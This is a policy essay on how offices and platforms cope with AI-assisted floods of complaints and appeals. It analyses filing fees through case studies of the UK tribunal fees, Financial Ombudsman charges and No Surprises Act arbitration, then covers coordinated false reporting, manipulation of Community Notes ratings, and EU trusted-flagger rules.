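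AI-written text is a poor warning sign to use in the first look at a challenge. Rosenbaum's *Generative complaints* cites an American study that found signs of it in 18% of complaints to the CFPB, and adds that AI may particularly help people less proficient in English. Third-party involvement is also an unreliable sign, because people may authorise someone to complain for them. The CFPB and a congressional subcommittee both found that the bureaus' filters for third parties were too broad and dismissed legitimate concerns. It would be fairer to ask whether the challenge names a specific error and includes evidence that a reviewer can check. Even this disadvantages someone like Maria, the engineer whose application an automated system screened out, if the employer won't let her test the system.

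Grouping submissions works best when many people comment on a single decision. RadicalxChange's *building the canals before the flood* describes a go-kart track at risk of losing its lease, whose supporters used AI to help write 3,682 submissions. The operator boasted that council staff would need 45 days to read the 345,000 words. One person reading at an ordinary speed could finish in a little over three days, so the estimate is either exaggerated or mostly time for logging and answering each submission. Software could sort the submissions by argument, and the council could answer each argument once. But AI can word every submission differently, so matching identical text would miss some.

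Individual disputes are harder to group because a thousand borrowers may paste the same chatbot paragraph into disputes about different debts, some of which will have been reported incorrectly. A credit bureau should therefore group disputes by lender and type of error instead of by wording. If one lender misreported 5,000 accounts in the same month, a single investigation could correct them all. The bureau could also answer a repeated dispute by pointing to its earlier decision, which would save a lot of time if the earlier review was sound. But Sheppard's fourth attempt was as justified as her first, and Equifax's agreement with the CFPB bars it from automatically dismissing repeated concerns from the same consumer.

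AI can speed up the reviews themselves. In 21 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments responded by introducing AI tools, mostly for single steps such as analysing public comments or spotting fake medical certificates. In the imaginary office, a tool that cut the time per case by a fifth would raise output to 2,500 a day and stop the queue from growing. Summaries of long filings might save that much time. But a summary could leave out the one page that matters, and a reviewer who reads only the summary hasn't assessed everything the person submitted. The European Ombudsman has explored using AI to summarise large documents but doesn't let it make decisions.

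A more cautious approach would let software grant challenges but never refuse them. The software could check with Ruth's bank whether she had repaid her loan and correct her file the same day. If it settled 600 of the 1,500 valid challenges this way, 1,900 challenges would remain for the reviewers, who can handle 2,000. Cheats would target whatever the software approves automatically, so it should check facts with the bank rather than rely on uploaded documents. Keith's challenge would still succeed, because his bank would truthfully confirm that he had paid off his loan, but a human reviewer would probably grant it too.

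Offices can also make some challenges unnecessary. Loosemore (2026), in *The end to governing in prose*, suggests that governments, with people's consent, use the data they already hold to offer them benefits and ask them to correct any mistakes. Similarly, a credit bureau could send people their records before a lender uses them. Loosemore acknowledges that such a system needs rules a machine can apply. An applicant who missed payments because she was ill would still need a person to consider her explanation.

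## Fees, deposits and other costs of filing

An office that receives more challenges than it can read can charge a fee for filing them. AI has removed much of the effort that used to limit filing, and a fee restores some of that limit. Whether the fee deters the right people depends on who pays, when they pay, and how much they stand to win.

### When it pays to file

Someone who cares only about money will file a challenge if

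p × G > F + e

where p is the chance of winning, G is what a win is worth to them, F is the fee they expect to pay, and e is the cost of their time and effort.

Suppose the lender charges 50 euros for an appeal and keeps the money whatever the outcome. Ruth, whose file lists a loan she has already repaid, has a 90% chance of winning. The small loan she wants is worth 50 euros to her, so her expected gain before the fee is 45 euros. That is less than the fee, so she doesn't appeal. Another applicant has invented an illness to explain his missed payments. He has only a 10% chance of winning, but the much larger loan he wants is worth 1,000 euros to him. His expected gain before the fee is 100 euros, so he appeals. The fee keeps out the stronger case because it screens applicants by how much they stand to win as well as by whether they are right.

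Refunding the fee to people who win their appeals helps. Ruth now expects to pay only 5 euros, a tenth of the fee, so she appeals. The man expects to pay 45 euros and still appeals. If the lender raises the refundable fee to 120 euros, he expects to pay 108 and does not appeal, while Ruth expects to pay 12 and still does. However, she has to find the 120 euros first. She also needs reviewers who recognise a good case. If careless reviewing cut her chance of winning to 50%, she would expect to gain 25 euros and pay 60, so she would not appeal.

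The effort of filing also deters appeals. If the man had to spend three hours on his appeal and valued each hour at 20 euros, the original 50-euro fee would have been enough to stop him, though those three hours would have stopped Ruth as well. Once an AI agent writes the appeal for pennies, that fee no longer stops him, so a fee that worked a few years ago may be too low now.

Some people gain from filing even when they lose, because filing can delay a decision, help them learn the decision rule or tie up a competitor. A fee that only losers pay works well against these filings, since most of them fail, but it has to exceed what the delay or the information is worth to the filer.

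### Fees for every claimant

Between 2013 and 2017, people in Britain had to pay to take their employer to an employment tribunal. A single claimant paid £390 in total for the simplest types of claim and £1,200 for the rest, which included unfair dismissal and discrimination. The government wanted to move some of the cost from taxpayers to users, deter weak claims and encourage people to settle early. Claims dropped by about two thirds, and there was no sign that only the stronger cases remained.

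Low-value claims and claims for something other than money fell the most, according to the official summary of the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of UNISON) (Appellant) v Lord Chancellor (Respondent)* (2017), the case that ended the fees. The filing model predicts this pattern. Tribunals could order a losing employer to repay the fee, but a claimant couldn't count on being repaid. Suppose winners collect their award and their fee only half the time. Someone with an 80% chance of winning £500 in unpaid wages then has a 40% chance of seeing any money. She expects to gain £200 and lose £234 in fees, so she drops a claim she would probably have won. Under the same assumption, someone with a 15% chance of winning £20,000 expects to gain £1,500 and lose £1,110 in fees, so he files.

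The government waived or reduced fees for some people. To qualify, a claimant and her partner usually had to have less than £3,000 between them in savings and other disposable capital, and the size of the reduction then depended on their income and number of children. The court looked at example households and found that some would have had to cut ordinary, reasonable spending to pay. It held that a fee isn't affordable if people on low to middle incomes can pay it only by giving up an acceptable standard of living. The court added that even an affordable fee may block access to justice if it is so large relative to the likely award that no sensible person would claim.

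The court accepted that the government's aims were legitimate, so the judgment doesn't rule out every fee. But the government hadn't shown that these fees were the least intrusive way to achieve those aims. The £1,200 fee also indirectly discriminated against women, who brought a larger share of the claims it applied to, and it was unrelated to the strength of a claim.

The UK Supreme Court reasoned that employment tribunals benefit more than just the people who bring claims, because employers who know that workers can enforce their rights have a reason to respect them. Similarly, an appeal that exposes a lender's faulty formula helps borrowers who never appealed, but the person who files it pays the whole fee.

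### A charge for repeat filers only

The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against British banks, lenders and insurers, introduced a narrower fee that applies only to professional representatives. Consumers can complain free of charge, but many used to go through claims management companies or law firms, which take a share of any award. These representatives also paid nothing, so they lost little by sending in weak cases in bulk. The Service's *Charging professional representatives* reviews what happened after 1 April 2025, when the Service began charging them £250 for each case beyond the first ten in a year. It refunds £175 if the complaint succeeds, leaving a net fee of £75.

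If the representative keeps K pounds from a win, and effort is ignored, filing pays when

p × K > 75p + 250(1 − p), which is the same as p > 250 / (K + 175)

The table compares this charge with a non-refundable £250 fee and a £250 deposit that winners get back in full. Each percentage is the lowest chance of winning at which a case is worth filing.

| Representative keeps | No refund | Ombudsman's charge | Full refund |
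|---|---|---|---|
| £300 | 83% | 53% | 45% |
| £1,500 | 17% | 15% | 14% |

The refund makes a big difference to small cases and hardly any to large ones, but the charge is still much harder on small cases. A representative who takes a quarter of the award earns £300 from an award of £1,200. A client with a 40% chance of winning that much has a reasonable complaint, but her representative will turn it down. Unlike the tribunal claimants, she can still file it herself for free.

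Representatives responded by bringing far fewer cases, 7,117 in 2025/26 compared with 85,230 the year before. The uphold rate for their cases rose from 25% to 37%, and the share they abandoned fell from 19% to 1%. Cases without a professional representative rose by 14%, from about 157,000 to 178,000. Only 43 representatives paid any fees, while another 443 stayed within their free allowance.

During the same period, the financial regulator had paused the handling of complaints about commission on car loans, which representatives had been filing in large numbers. The figures above exclude those complaints, so the pause can't directly explain the drop. It may have had indirect effects, for example if representatives laid off staff, and the ombudsman accepts that it makes long-term trends hard to judge. The ombudsman's quarterly figures include car loan commission, and they make the change look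 larger than it was. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026), representatives of all kinds, including friends and relatives, brought 45% of cases in April to June 2025 and 10% a year later. Professional representatives brought 1,800 cases in the later quarter, or 3% of the total, so they had not returned in large numbers.

Representatives may also have hurried to file before the charge began, which would have inflated the earlier total. When the ombudsman compiled its review, 38% of the cases representatives brought in 2025/26 were still open. The 37% uphold rate covers resolved cases from the first nine months of the year, so it could change as slower and perhaps more difficult cases are resolved.

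The uphold rate can also rise while fewer people succeed. Successes in represented cases fell from about 21,300 (a quarter of 85,230) to about 2,600 (37% of 7,117). Both estimates are too high because some cases end without a decision, but that can't explain such a large fall. Even if all of the roughly 22,000 extra direct cases came from people who would otherwise have used a representative, and 30% succeeded, as direct cases did that year, that would add only about 6,500 successes. Several thousand people with good complaints may therefore have got nothing, unless their banks settled with them earlier. Representatives gave the ombudsman mixed reports on whether banks were doing so.

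The representatives' objections fit the model. They told the ombudsman that they had become more averse to risk and often dropped low-value cases, keeping those most likely to win. Paying first and waiting for the refund strained their cash flow. They also said that some vulnerable people won't complain without help, and that some financial firms withhold details a representative needs to build a strong case. The Financial Ombudsman Service replies that access has held up, citing the rise in direct cases and surveys in which the share of its users from lower social grades rose from 41% to 49%. This is somewhat reassuring, but surveys of the service's users leave out people who gave up.

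In April 2026 the ombudsman stopped charging most representatives before a case closes, which deals with the complaint about cash flow. Many financial firms want the charge raised to £680, the fee they pay for each case. If the refund for a win stayed at £175, a representative would pay £505 for each case it won. It would lose money on a case from which it keeps £300, even if it were certain to win.

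### Arbitration in which the filers usually win

Charging repeat filers works badly if they have a lot to gain and usually win. The US No Surprises Act protects patients from unexpected bills for emergency care, and some other treatment, from providers outside their insurer's network. The insurer pays the provider an initial amount. If the two sides can't agree on a final price within 30 business days, either can go to arbitration. Each names a figure, and the arbitrator has to choose one. Both sides are businesses, and the provider nearly always files.

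Federal agencies expected about 22,000 disputes a year under the No Surprises Act. In 2025 there were 2.6 million, and providers won about 85% of those that arbitrators decided, according to Hoadley and Watts in *Spending On IDR Process Pushes No Surprises Act Costs To More Than*. *Five Problems With No Surprises Act Arbitration and How to Fix Them* (Duffy and White, 2026) cites an insurers' survey in which only about 6% of the claims covered by the law went to arbitration in 2024.

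Each side pays a nonrefundable administrative fee, which was $115 for most of this period. The loser also pays the arbitrator, usually between $425 and $800 for a single dispute in 2026. The risk of losing was meant to push both sides towards reasonable figures.

A rough calculation shows why it hasn't. Take a service for which the insurer's median in-network price is $300. Initial payments are typically about 90% of that price, or $270. When providers won in 2025, the median award was 445% of that price, or $1,335, so a win adds about $1,065. A provider with an 85% chance of winning therefore expects to gain about $905. It also expects to pay about $205 in fees, made up of $115 in administrative fees and $90 for a 15% chance of paying the arbitrator's $600 charge. Leaving aside staff time, filing would be worthwhile unless the administrative fee exceeded $800.

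This matches past experience. The administrative fee rose from $50 to $115 in early 2024, as the American Hospital Association reported (AHA, 2023). Disputes still more than doubled, from 679,317 in 2023 to 1,463,868 in 2024, according to the *Interim Report on the Cooling Off Period* (2026) from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which helps run the process. The higher fee may have prevented some disputes, but too few to slow the growth noticeably.

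Providers win 85% of the time, so the loser-pays rule makes insurers pay for most of the arbitration that providers start. This should give insurers a reason to offer more, but their offers have stayed close to the network price.

Providers also get the first choice of arbitrator, and arbitrators earn a fee only for disputes they accept as eligible and decide. An arbitrator who often rules for insurers can therefore expect less work. Hoadley and Watts found that in the last quarter of 2025 one arbitration company, Island Peer Review Organization, ruled for providers in 99.4% of disputes, while Medical Evaluators of Texas did so in 54.5%. The companies that favoured providers most also handled the most cases. Some of this may reflect differences between the disputes they received. But if both companies charged the loser $600, a provider would expect to pay less than $4 per dispute with Island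 and $273 with Medical Evaluators, so choosing the arbitrator can almost eliminate the fee's deterrent effect.

Providers and insurers disagree about whether any of this is abuse. If insurers start with unreasonably low payments, providers should win most disputes. HFMA's *New data on No Surprises Act IDR cases show providers won often* reports that a federal judge in Georgia found it highly plausible that the insurer in one case was doing this to increase its profits. The judge thought a vast conspiracy between providers and arbitrators highly improbable. Courts have dismissed several insurers' lawsuits against HaloMD, a company that files disputes for providers, though appeals are under way. In Fierce Healthcare's *Costs tied to No Surprises Act's IDR process hit $22B in 2025*, which covers the study by Hoadley and Watts, Radiology Partners, another large filer, quoted the judge's remark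 about low offers. TeamHealth, a third large filer, said insurers should take part fully in disputes so that they stop losing by default.

Defaults don't explain much of the win rate. CMS's *Supplemental Background on Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Public Use Files* reports that providers still won 84% of the decisions in the second half of 2025 in which neither side defaulted. Low initial payments may explain more, but they probably don't justify all the awards. In neurology, the median winning award in 2025 was more than 24 times the network price. Arbitrators and filers could produce this result without conspiring if arbitrators depend on filers for work and filers learn what arbitrators will accept.

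### Who files, and what a cheaper fee does

Filing is highly concentrated. Hoadley and Watts calculate that Radiology Partners, HaloMD and TeamHealth filed over three quarters of the items that arbitrators resolved in 2025. CMS's figure for the three largest filers is 38%, because it counts disputes filed in the second half of the year, and one dispute can contain many items. Radiology Partners ranks first by items but isn't among the top three by disputes. By either measure, a few companies can spread their fees, staff and experience over a very large number of filings. *New data, same problem* (Mansell and Gallamore, 2026) notes that large medical groups owned by private equity firms can easily absorb the fees and have learned how to use the process profitably. Many small local practices don't seem to use it, even though they may have the same complaints about low payments.

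In June 2026 the agencies cut the administrative fee from $115 to $15. The law requires the fee to cover the cost of running the process and no more. Davis and O'Brien (2026), in *It's been served*, explain that the agencies expect to spend $119.4 million and to spread that cost over many more disputes than before. With two sides paying $15 each, it would take about four million disputes to cover it. A fee set this way falls as filings rise, which is the opposite of what a deterrent should do.

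The agencies had earlier proposed $150 for an ordinary dispute and $75 for a small one, according to HFMA's *Dispute resolution likely to be more disruptive*. They dropped that plan. The College of American Pathologists (CAP) had reasonably argued that a high flat fee could shut pathologists out completely, since most of their bills are low. In the calculation above, a service with a network price of $50 brings an expected gain of about $150, which did not cover the $205 in expected fees but now covers the $105.

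The cut also makes ineligible filings cheaper. In the second half of 2025, arbitrators found 19% of disputes ineligible, often because a state law applied or because the provider had filed too soon after an earlier case. Checking eligibility reportedly takes 50% to 80% of arbitrators' time (American College of Radiology, *ACR Detailed Summary Federal Independent Dispute Resolution (IDR) Operations Final Rule*, 2026). But arbitrators earn nothing from a dispute they reject, so a provider that files one now pays only $15. The insurer also pays $15, because CMS's *Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Operations Final Rule* (2026) makes both sides pay whether or not the dispute is eligible.

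The agencies project that the lower fee will increase disputes by about 30%, Duffy and White report, but the agencies also expect other changes to cut ineligible filings by half or more. The lower fee took effect almost immediately, on 11 June according to CMS's *Federal IDR Operations Implementation Timeline*, but many of the other changes will take much longer.

Providers filed about 1.75 million disputes in the first half of 2026, 50% more than a year earlier, but nearly all of that growth came before the fee cut. Holland & Hart's *Revamp of The No Surprises Act Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Process* (2026) gives 6,336,032 disputes from the start of the process to the end of May. Subtracting the official yearly totals up to 2025 leaves about 287,000 a month for January to May, and an estimated 317,000 for June. That 10% increase is roughly what the existing trend would have produced,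 but June was too early to reveal much about the effect of the lower fee. A provider that decided on 11 June to contest a bill it would previously have let go first had to negotiate for 30 business days, so its dispute would have arrived in late July at the earliest.

### Sliding fees, waivers and allowances

A fee proportional to the amount at stake would not keep Ruth from filing. If the lender charges 20% of what a win is worth, Ruth pays 10 euros and expects to gain 45, while the man with the invented illness pays 200 and expects to gain 100. If the fee is a share s of the gain G, and p is the chance of winning, filing is worthwhile when p × G > s × G, which simplifies to p > s. With a 20% fee, anyone with a better than 20% chance of winning files and nobody else does.

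This result does not hold for very small claims because of the effort involved, and the office also has to know what a win is worth. A lender knows the size of the loan but not how badly the applicant needs it. Many challenges don't concern money. Someone who wants a platform to restore a post, or an employer to admit that it discriminated, may care a great deal but be unable to state a monetary value. A sliding fee therefore suits payment disputes between businesses better than appeals by individuals. Congress would have to authorise one for the No Surprises Act, and Duffy and White list higher or tiered fees among the possible reforms.

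Refundable deposits require less information, but people must have cash up front, and the system depends on accurate review. Deposits also put cautious people at a disadvantage. A firm with a thousand cases and a 60% chance in each can be fairly sure of getting about 600 deposits back. Someone with one case and the same chance might lose a week's food money, so she may not file even though she would gain on average. The office could charge her only if she loses, but it would then have to collect debts from people who can't pay.

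Waivers can protect poor claimants, but they require a second application and an eligibility threshold. The tribunal scheme shows how such a threshold affects households just above it. Granting the waiver automatically to anyone who already receives a means-tested benefit would at least spare those claimants the second application. It would also attract repeat filers, who could look for clients with waivers and file in their names, so the waiver should cover the individual and not the firm filing for her.

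A free allowance avoids most of these questions because it depends on the number of filings, not on income. The ombudsman's ten free cases meant that about nine in ten professional representatives paid nothing, and nobody had to check what they could afford. However, a large filer can get around the allowance by splitting into many small ones, which is difficult for a law firm but much easier for someone who can register again with just another email address.

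### Friction that costs time instead of money

Offices can also impose waiting periods, long forms and compulsory first steps. The No Surprises Act makes the side that filed a dispute wait 90 days after the decision before starting a similar one with the same opponent. The pause was meant to let the two sides use the decision to settle other bills. In its interim report, the agency could not determine whether the pause had helped them do so, and the number of disputes still rose steeply every year. About 11% of disputes begin after a pause ends, which suggests that some providers hold their claims until then.

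The pause has also led to new disagreements between insurers and providers. Insurers object to 11% of disputes on the grounds that the 90 days aren't over, and arbitrators agree in about 4%. Some providers complain that pauses overlap. If a decision on an earlier dispute arrives on the 89th day, another 90 days begin, and a provider that constantly bills for the same service could wait for years. The agencies have since shortened the pause to 30 business days for disputes that combine several items.

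Forms work better when they collect information the reviewer needs. Under the new rules, a provider that wants to negotiate must identify the insurer, the service, the initial payment and the rate it wants, and attach the insurer's payment record. That information helps the insurer spot an ineligible dispute before it reaches an arbitrator. The ombudsman introduced an online form for similar reasons when it began charging representatives, so some of the improvement in cases brought by representatives may be due to the form.

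The agencies also considered making providers explain why they were opening negotiations, but dropped the idea after the radiologists objected that it would be a burden. They were probably right to drop it, because a language model can write a plausible explanation in seconds, so the requirement would mostly have slowed down people who write their own. Long essays, repeated notices and awkward menus have the same problem, as perhaps do the steps the CFPB has added to its complaints portal. A closing statement from the bank is different because Ruth already has one, while someone with no repaid loan would have to forge it.

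### Who should pay, and when

Individuals should be able to file their first challenges free. A fee high enough to stop a determined cheat will also stop many honest people with small claims, and the tribunals' experience suggests that fee waivers won't help enough of them. Charging repeat filers makes more sense because they can judge their chances, spread their losses and skip weak cases. They should pay when a case closes, and mainly when they lose. Where the stakes are known, the fee should rise with them, or repeat filers will concentrate on large claims.

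The organisation that made the decision should also bear some of the cost, but charging it for every case can encourage baseless complaints. British financial firms owe the ombudsman £680 for a case even if they win, less £175 if the complaint came from a representative who was also charged a fee. A bank facing a baseless £300 complaint can therefore save money by settling, and a representative who knows this can profit from complaints that would fail. Charging the organisation only when it loses would remove this incentive to settle and still give it a reason to decide correctly the first time, but somebody else would have to fund the cases it wins.

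Fees and other filing costs don't help if the filer can steer cases towards a friendly judge. The No Surprises Act would probably work better if the agencies assigned arbitrators at random and paid them for checking eligibility, whichever way they ruled. Filers who submit many ineligible disputes could pay for those checks, and Hoadley and Watts suggest that Congress could penalise such filers.

AI makes it harder to distinguish individuals from repeat filers. The ombudsman can charge a representative because the representative submits the case. But if a company sells an app that finds and writes possible complaints and has customers submit them, the ombudsman could receive 50,000 complaints from 50,000 individuals, all free to file. Charging those customers would mean charging individuals, as the tribunal fees did. Charging the company is fairer if it takes a share of the winnings, since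 it then chooses cases much as a representative does. The maker of a general-purpose assistant with a flat subscription earns nothing from an extra complaint, so charging it a fee would do little to improve the complaints people write with the assistant.

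## Coordinated reporting used to silence others

Reports are usually free because a platform can hardly charge people to report a threat or a scam. A group that wants a journalist off a platform can therefore easily accuse her of breaking the platform's rules. If the platform suspends her account and restores it three days later, the group may still have kept her quiet during an election or a protest.

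### From a report to a suspension

Platforms rarely publish exactly how they handle reports, but a simple system might count the accounts that have reported a post and turn that count into a score, perhaps adding points if the alleged offence is serious. If the score reached a threshold, the system would hide the post or suspend the account. A person would review the case later, sometimes only if the account's owner appealed.

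Suppose a platform hides any post that 50 accounts have reported. The number of reports is a proxy for harm, but 50 accounts can report a post whatever it contains. Keith changed his own figures to get a loan, whereas here strangers change the figure that decides whether a user's post is hidden, and she can't stop them.

Hiding posts after a fixed number of reports also goes wrong without any attackers. If the threshold is 50, a post seen by a million people is hidden when one viewer in 20,000 reports it, while a scam sent to 40 people stays up even if all of them report it. The platform could instead hide posts that 1% of viewers report. The popular post would then need 10,000 reports, but two people could hide a post that only 200 had seen.

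It is safer for the threshold to trigger a review instead of a removal, because 50 false reports then waste only a few minutes of a reviewer's time. But a real threat would stay up until a reviewer reached it, so platforms have good reason to act on the most dangerous content before reviewing it. Attackers can exploit this by choosing the accusations that bring the quickest penalty.

### Weighting reporters by their record

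A platform can also give more weight to people whose earlier reports were right. One simple formula is

weight = (correct reports + 1) / (total reports + 2)

Someone with no record gets a weight of one half, and the added numbers matter less as the record grows. Suppose the platform acts on a post when the weights of everyone who reported it add up to 4.

| Reporters | Record of each | Weight of each | Total weight |
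|---|---|---|---|
| 50 known attackers | 2 correct of 40 | 0.07 | 3.6 |
| 5 careful reporters | 18 correct of 20 | 0.86 | 4.3 |
| 50 new accounts | None | 0.50 | 25 |

The five careful reporters now count for more than the 50 attackers. But 50 new accounts pass the threshold six times over, so the scheme fails against anyone who can create them. Requiring older accounts may not help much, since Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had probably stockpiled to use once they had aged.

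The platform could remove the added 1 from the top of the formula, which would give new accounts no weight. The careful reporters would still reach 4.1. However, a woman who joins the platform to report a stalker would have no influence. Attackers can also earn a good record. If five of them each report 20 posts, mostly obvious spam, and are right about 18, their reports will carry as much weight as the careful reporters', and they can then use that weight against a journalist.

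The platform must also decide which earlier reports were correct. If it counts every report that led to a removal, a successful false campaign improves the attackers' records. Under the original formula, eight new accounts are enough to reach the threshold of 4. If they get a harmless post removed and its owner doesn't appeal, each has one correct report out of one and a weight of two thirds, so six of them are enough next time. A model retrained on such removals would learn the same mistakes. The platform should therefore count only reports that a person has checked, including a random sample of those that nobody appealed.

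### Campaigns since 2021

In December 2021, Meta announced that it had removed a network in Vietnam for mass reporting. Its members falsely reported activists and other critics of the government, filing hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against a target (Gleicher, 2021, *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report*). They relied mainly on authentic and duplicate accounts, so catching fake names would not have been enough to stop them. That July, the company had removed another Vietnamese group, E47, which urged its members to report posts they didn't like (VOI, *Facebook Removes Network Of Accounts Used To Report Posts From Anti-government Activists*). Meta also removed a Russian network that had repeatedly reported people in Ukraine and Russia for fictitious violations (Meta, 2022).

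These disclosures are good evidence that such campaigns exist, because Meta can see who files each report. They are weaker evidence of how often the campaigns work, because Gleicher describes what the Vietnamese network attempted but not how many people lost their accounts. Meta's August 2026 report covers five kinds of threat, but not mass reporting. Much of the recent evidence comes instead from targets and the groups that support them, who can see a suspension but not the reports that led to it.

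The best-documented recent case is in Serbia. MFRR's *Serbia* (2026), a statement by a network of press freedom groups, cites at least 12 coordinated attacks on the Instagram accounts of independent media between 8 and 30 January 2026. Two photojournalists lost their accounts after dozens of fake profiles filed false reports against them. Other attackers sent thousands of fake followers to an account, apparently to get it suspended for unusual activity. Meta restored all the accounts after their owners contacted its support team directly.

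SHARE Foundation's *Instagram Sabotage* draws on testimony from twenty affected users. The attacks typically began on Friday evenings, probably to delay a response. Almost nobody got a clear explanation for the suspension. Most users eventually reached a human reviewer, who promptly restored the account, which suggests that the automated step was at fault. SHARE Foundation is cautious about what caused the suspensions, because one organisation lost its account without a surge in followers and one news outlet kept its account despite a surge. These users had unusual help, including from international organisations that alerted Meta, so an ordinary user might have waited much longer.

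Two other cases from 2026 suggest that attackers don't always need large numbers. In Albania, protesters against a luxury coastal development lost posts and whole accounts, mostly after repeated copyright complaints. Repro Uncensored's *Coordinated Digital Attacks Target Activists Documenting Albania’s Flamingo Revolution* documents dozens of cases and reports that one person who filed complaints admitted receiving $1,800 in cryptocurrency to take down several accounts. The group argues that platforms restricted accounts before checking whether the complaints were legitimate.

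In Bangladesh, five journalists and activists lost their Facebook accounts on 21 and 22 May, shortly after strangers contacted them. Dismislab's *Send. Unsent. Suspended* reports that Meta accused three of sexual solicitation and one of human exploitation. Platforms are likely to act on accusations like these before checking them. One journalist got her account back, lost it again in June and recovered it in July, but at least two of the activists were still locked out when Dismislab published its investigation. A group that supports the ousted Awami League claimed responsibility for a wider campaign. Dismislab could not verify that claim or establish exactly what triggered the suspensions, and Meta did not answer its questions.

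The evidence from Ethiopia is weaker. TikTok creators there blame mass reporting for sudden suspensions, and some believe it is sold as a service. In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ethiopia media report alleges that the weaponization of content moderation is silencing*, TikTok replies that the claims rest on a few anecdotes and that it reviews the videos people report. Creators can easily mistake an ordinary suspension for an attack, especially if the platform doesn't explain it.

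Coordination doesn't prove bad faith either. In 2024, a TikTok user verbally attacked a murdered Ethiopian girl and her mother and claimed the mother deserved to be raped. Global Voices' *The murder of a young girl in Ethiopia reveals TikTok’s content moderation* (2024) describes how other users organised reporting campaigns against him and held online gatherings that drew thousands of people. A platform that discarded every burst of coordinated reports would have ignored their reports. Gleicher's definition of mass reporting sensibly covers only groups that try to get something taken down incorrectly, but somebody has to look at the content to apply it.

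### Community Notes and agreement across viewpoints

Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, uses a public rule designed to resist organised blocs. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A note doesn't remove the post, but X has the same problem as a platform that counts reports, because many raters may belong to one camp.

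X's answer is to separate how good a note is from how well it suits the people who rated it. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the core model as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how much more generous or strict a particular rater is. The viewpoint factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single scale, which usually corresponds to left and right in politics. If both are on the same side, their product is positive and the model predicts a higher rating. The note intercept, i_n, measures the support that isn't explained by viewpoint or generosity. X normally publishes a note only if its intercept is above 0.40.

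The algorithm finds the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the penalty on intercepts is five times as heavy as the penalty on viewpoint factors. The algorithm therefore attributes much of the support to viewpoint instead of quality if a shared viewpoint could explain the ratings.

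Suppose raters form two camps of equal size with viewpoints of +0.5 and −0.5, μ is 0.17 (as on X), and nobody is especially generous or strict. With the raters' positions fixed, the model gives these results.

| Ratings | Note intercept | Above 0.40? |
|---|---|---|
| Both camps rate the note helpful | 0.72 | Yes |
| One camp rates it helpful, the other doesn't rate it | 0.35 | No |
| One camp rates it helpful, the other not helpful | 0.29 | No |

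In the second case, a million more raters from the same camp would not raise the intercept to 0.40. A less extreme camp could push a note past that threshold by itself, but X also rejects notes whose viewpoint factor is too far from zero and requires several helpful ratings from each side.

Attackers can still try to pose as raters from two camps. Selvam and colleagues used X's public data to calculate how many extra ratings would push recent notes over the threshold. Up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores needed fewer than ten extra ratings, if the accounts appeared to hold suitably different views. With the range of viewpoints that simulated attackers actually achieved, the figure was 7.0%. No note that scored low enough for X to label it unhelpful could be pushed over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings. The estimated cost of manipulating one note was about $30, nearly all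 of it for phone plans, because X requires each rater to have a verified phone number.

These figures cover only the core model. X also looks for accounts that often rate the same notes and checks whether a note would still pass without the most active 0.1% of raters. In response to the study, X added a comparison with ratings it requested from contributors. If a note scores much worse among those raters, X doesn't publish it. Attackers can't choose whom X asks, so if X asked 1% of raters, attackers would need about 100 times as many accounts. Four of the study's seven authors work on Community Notes at X. They know the system well, but outsiders should also test the new check.

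Truong and colleagues studied the opposite attack, in which raters mark down notes that deserve to appear. They ran X's public code on simulated ratings from 10,750 raters. When about 20% of raters worked together against helpful notes from one side, none of those notes appeared, while notes from the other side were unaffected. In more polarised simulations, 5% could be enough to block most of the targeted notes.

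X also filters out raters if fewer than two thirds of their ratings match the final outcomes, which is a form of weighting raters by their record. In the simulations, this filter worked when there were few bad raters but failed once they made up about 12% of all raters, even if they didn't coordinate. By then they had changed the outcomes, so enough of their ratings matched for them to pass the filter. False reporters can build good records in the same way when a platform counts their successful reports as correct.

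The two studies give different estimates of how many accounts an attack needs because they measure different things. Suppressing a whole side's notes might take 20% of raters, or roughly 230,000 of the about 1.15 million in X's data, while ten accounts could be enough to tip a single borderline note. X should therefore worry more about small attacks on particular notes than about a takeover of the whole system.

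This protection also blocks and delays notes from honest contributors. Only about 8% of proposed notes appear, according to Truong and colleagues, and those take 26 hours on average, by which time most people have seen the post. Raising the threshold would make attacks harder but hold back more good notes. Stricter identity checks would exclude some legitimate raters. Asking a random sample seems better, because everyone can still rate and X doesn't need to know who is honest.

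Publishing the code and ratings helps attackers plan, but it also let outside researchers find these weaknesses. But agreement across viewpoints would be harder to use for reports, because a threat in a private message has only one witness, and people who dislike a minority may see nothing wrong with abuse aimed at it. Requiring their agreement would leave that abuse online. A platform could still use such agreement to decide which reports to review first.

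### Trusted flaggers and suspended reporters in EU law

The European Union's Digital Services Act tries to sort reporters by reliability, but it first sets rules for the reports themselves. In the text published by the Council of the EU, Article 16 lets anyone notify a platform of illegal content and requires the platform to make it easy to include an explanation, the exact location, the sender's name and email address, and a statement of good faith. The platform must then decide diligently and objectively. Removing a post merely because 50 people reported it would be hard to reconcile with that duty.

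Article 22 creates trusted flaggers, organisations whose notices platforms must handle first. A national regulator awards the status to bodies that are expert in detecting illegal content, independent of platforms, and accurate. Trusted flaggers must publish yearly reports on their notices. If a platform shows that a flagger has sent many inaccurate notices, the regulator can investigate. It suspends the flagger's status during the investigation and can revoke it afterwards. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft trusted flaggers guidelines* (2026) stresses that platforms still have to check whether the content is illegal.

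A trusted flagger has a reputation to lose, unlike a new account. Regulators have approved more than 70 trusted flaggers, but these submit only about 0.1% of the notices that very large platforms receive, according to Euroconsumers (2026). The other 99.9% come from people and groups without the status, whose notices move down the queue whenever trusted flaggers get priority. Platforms and others also run their own schemes. Radel-Cormann (2026), in *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*, mentions 47 of these, which often choose their members by reputation. That favours established organisations over a small local group that may know more about the abuse it reports.

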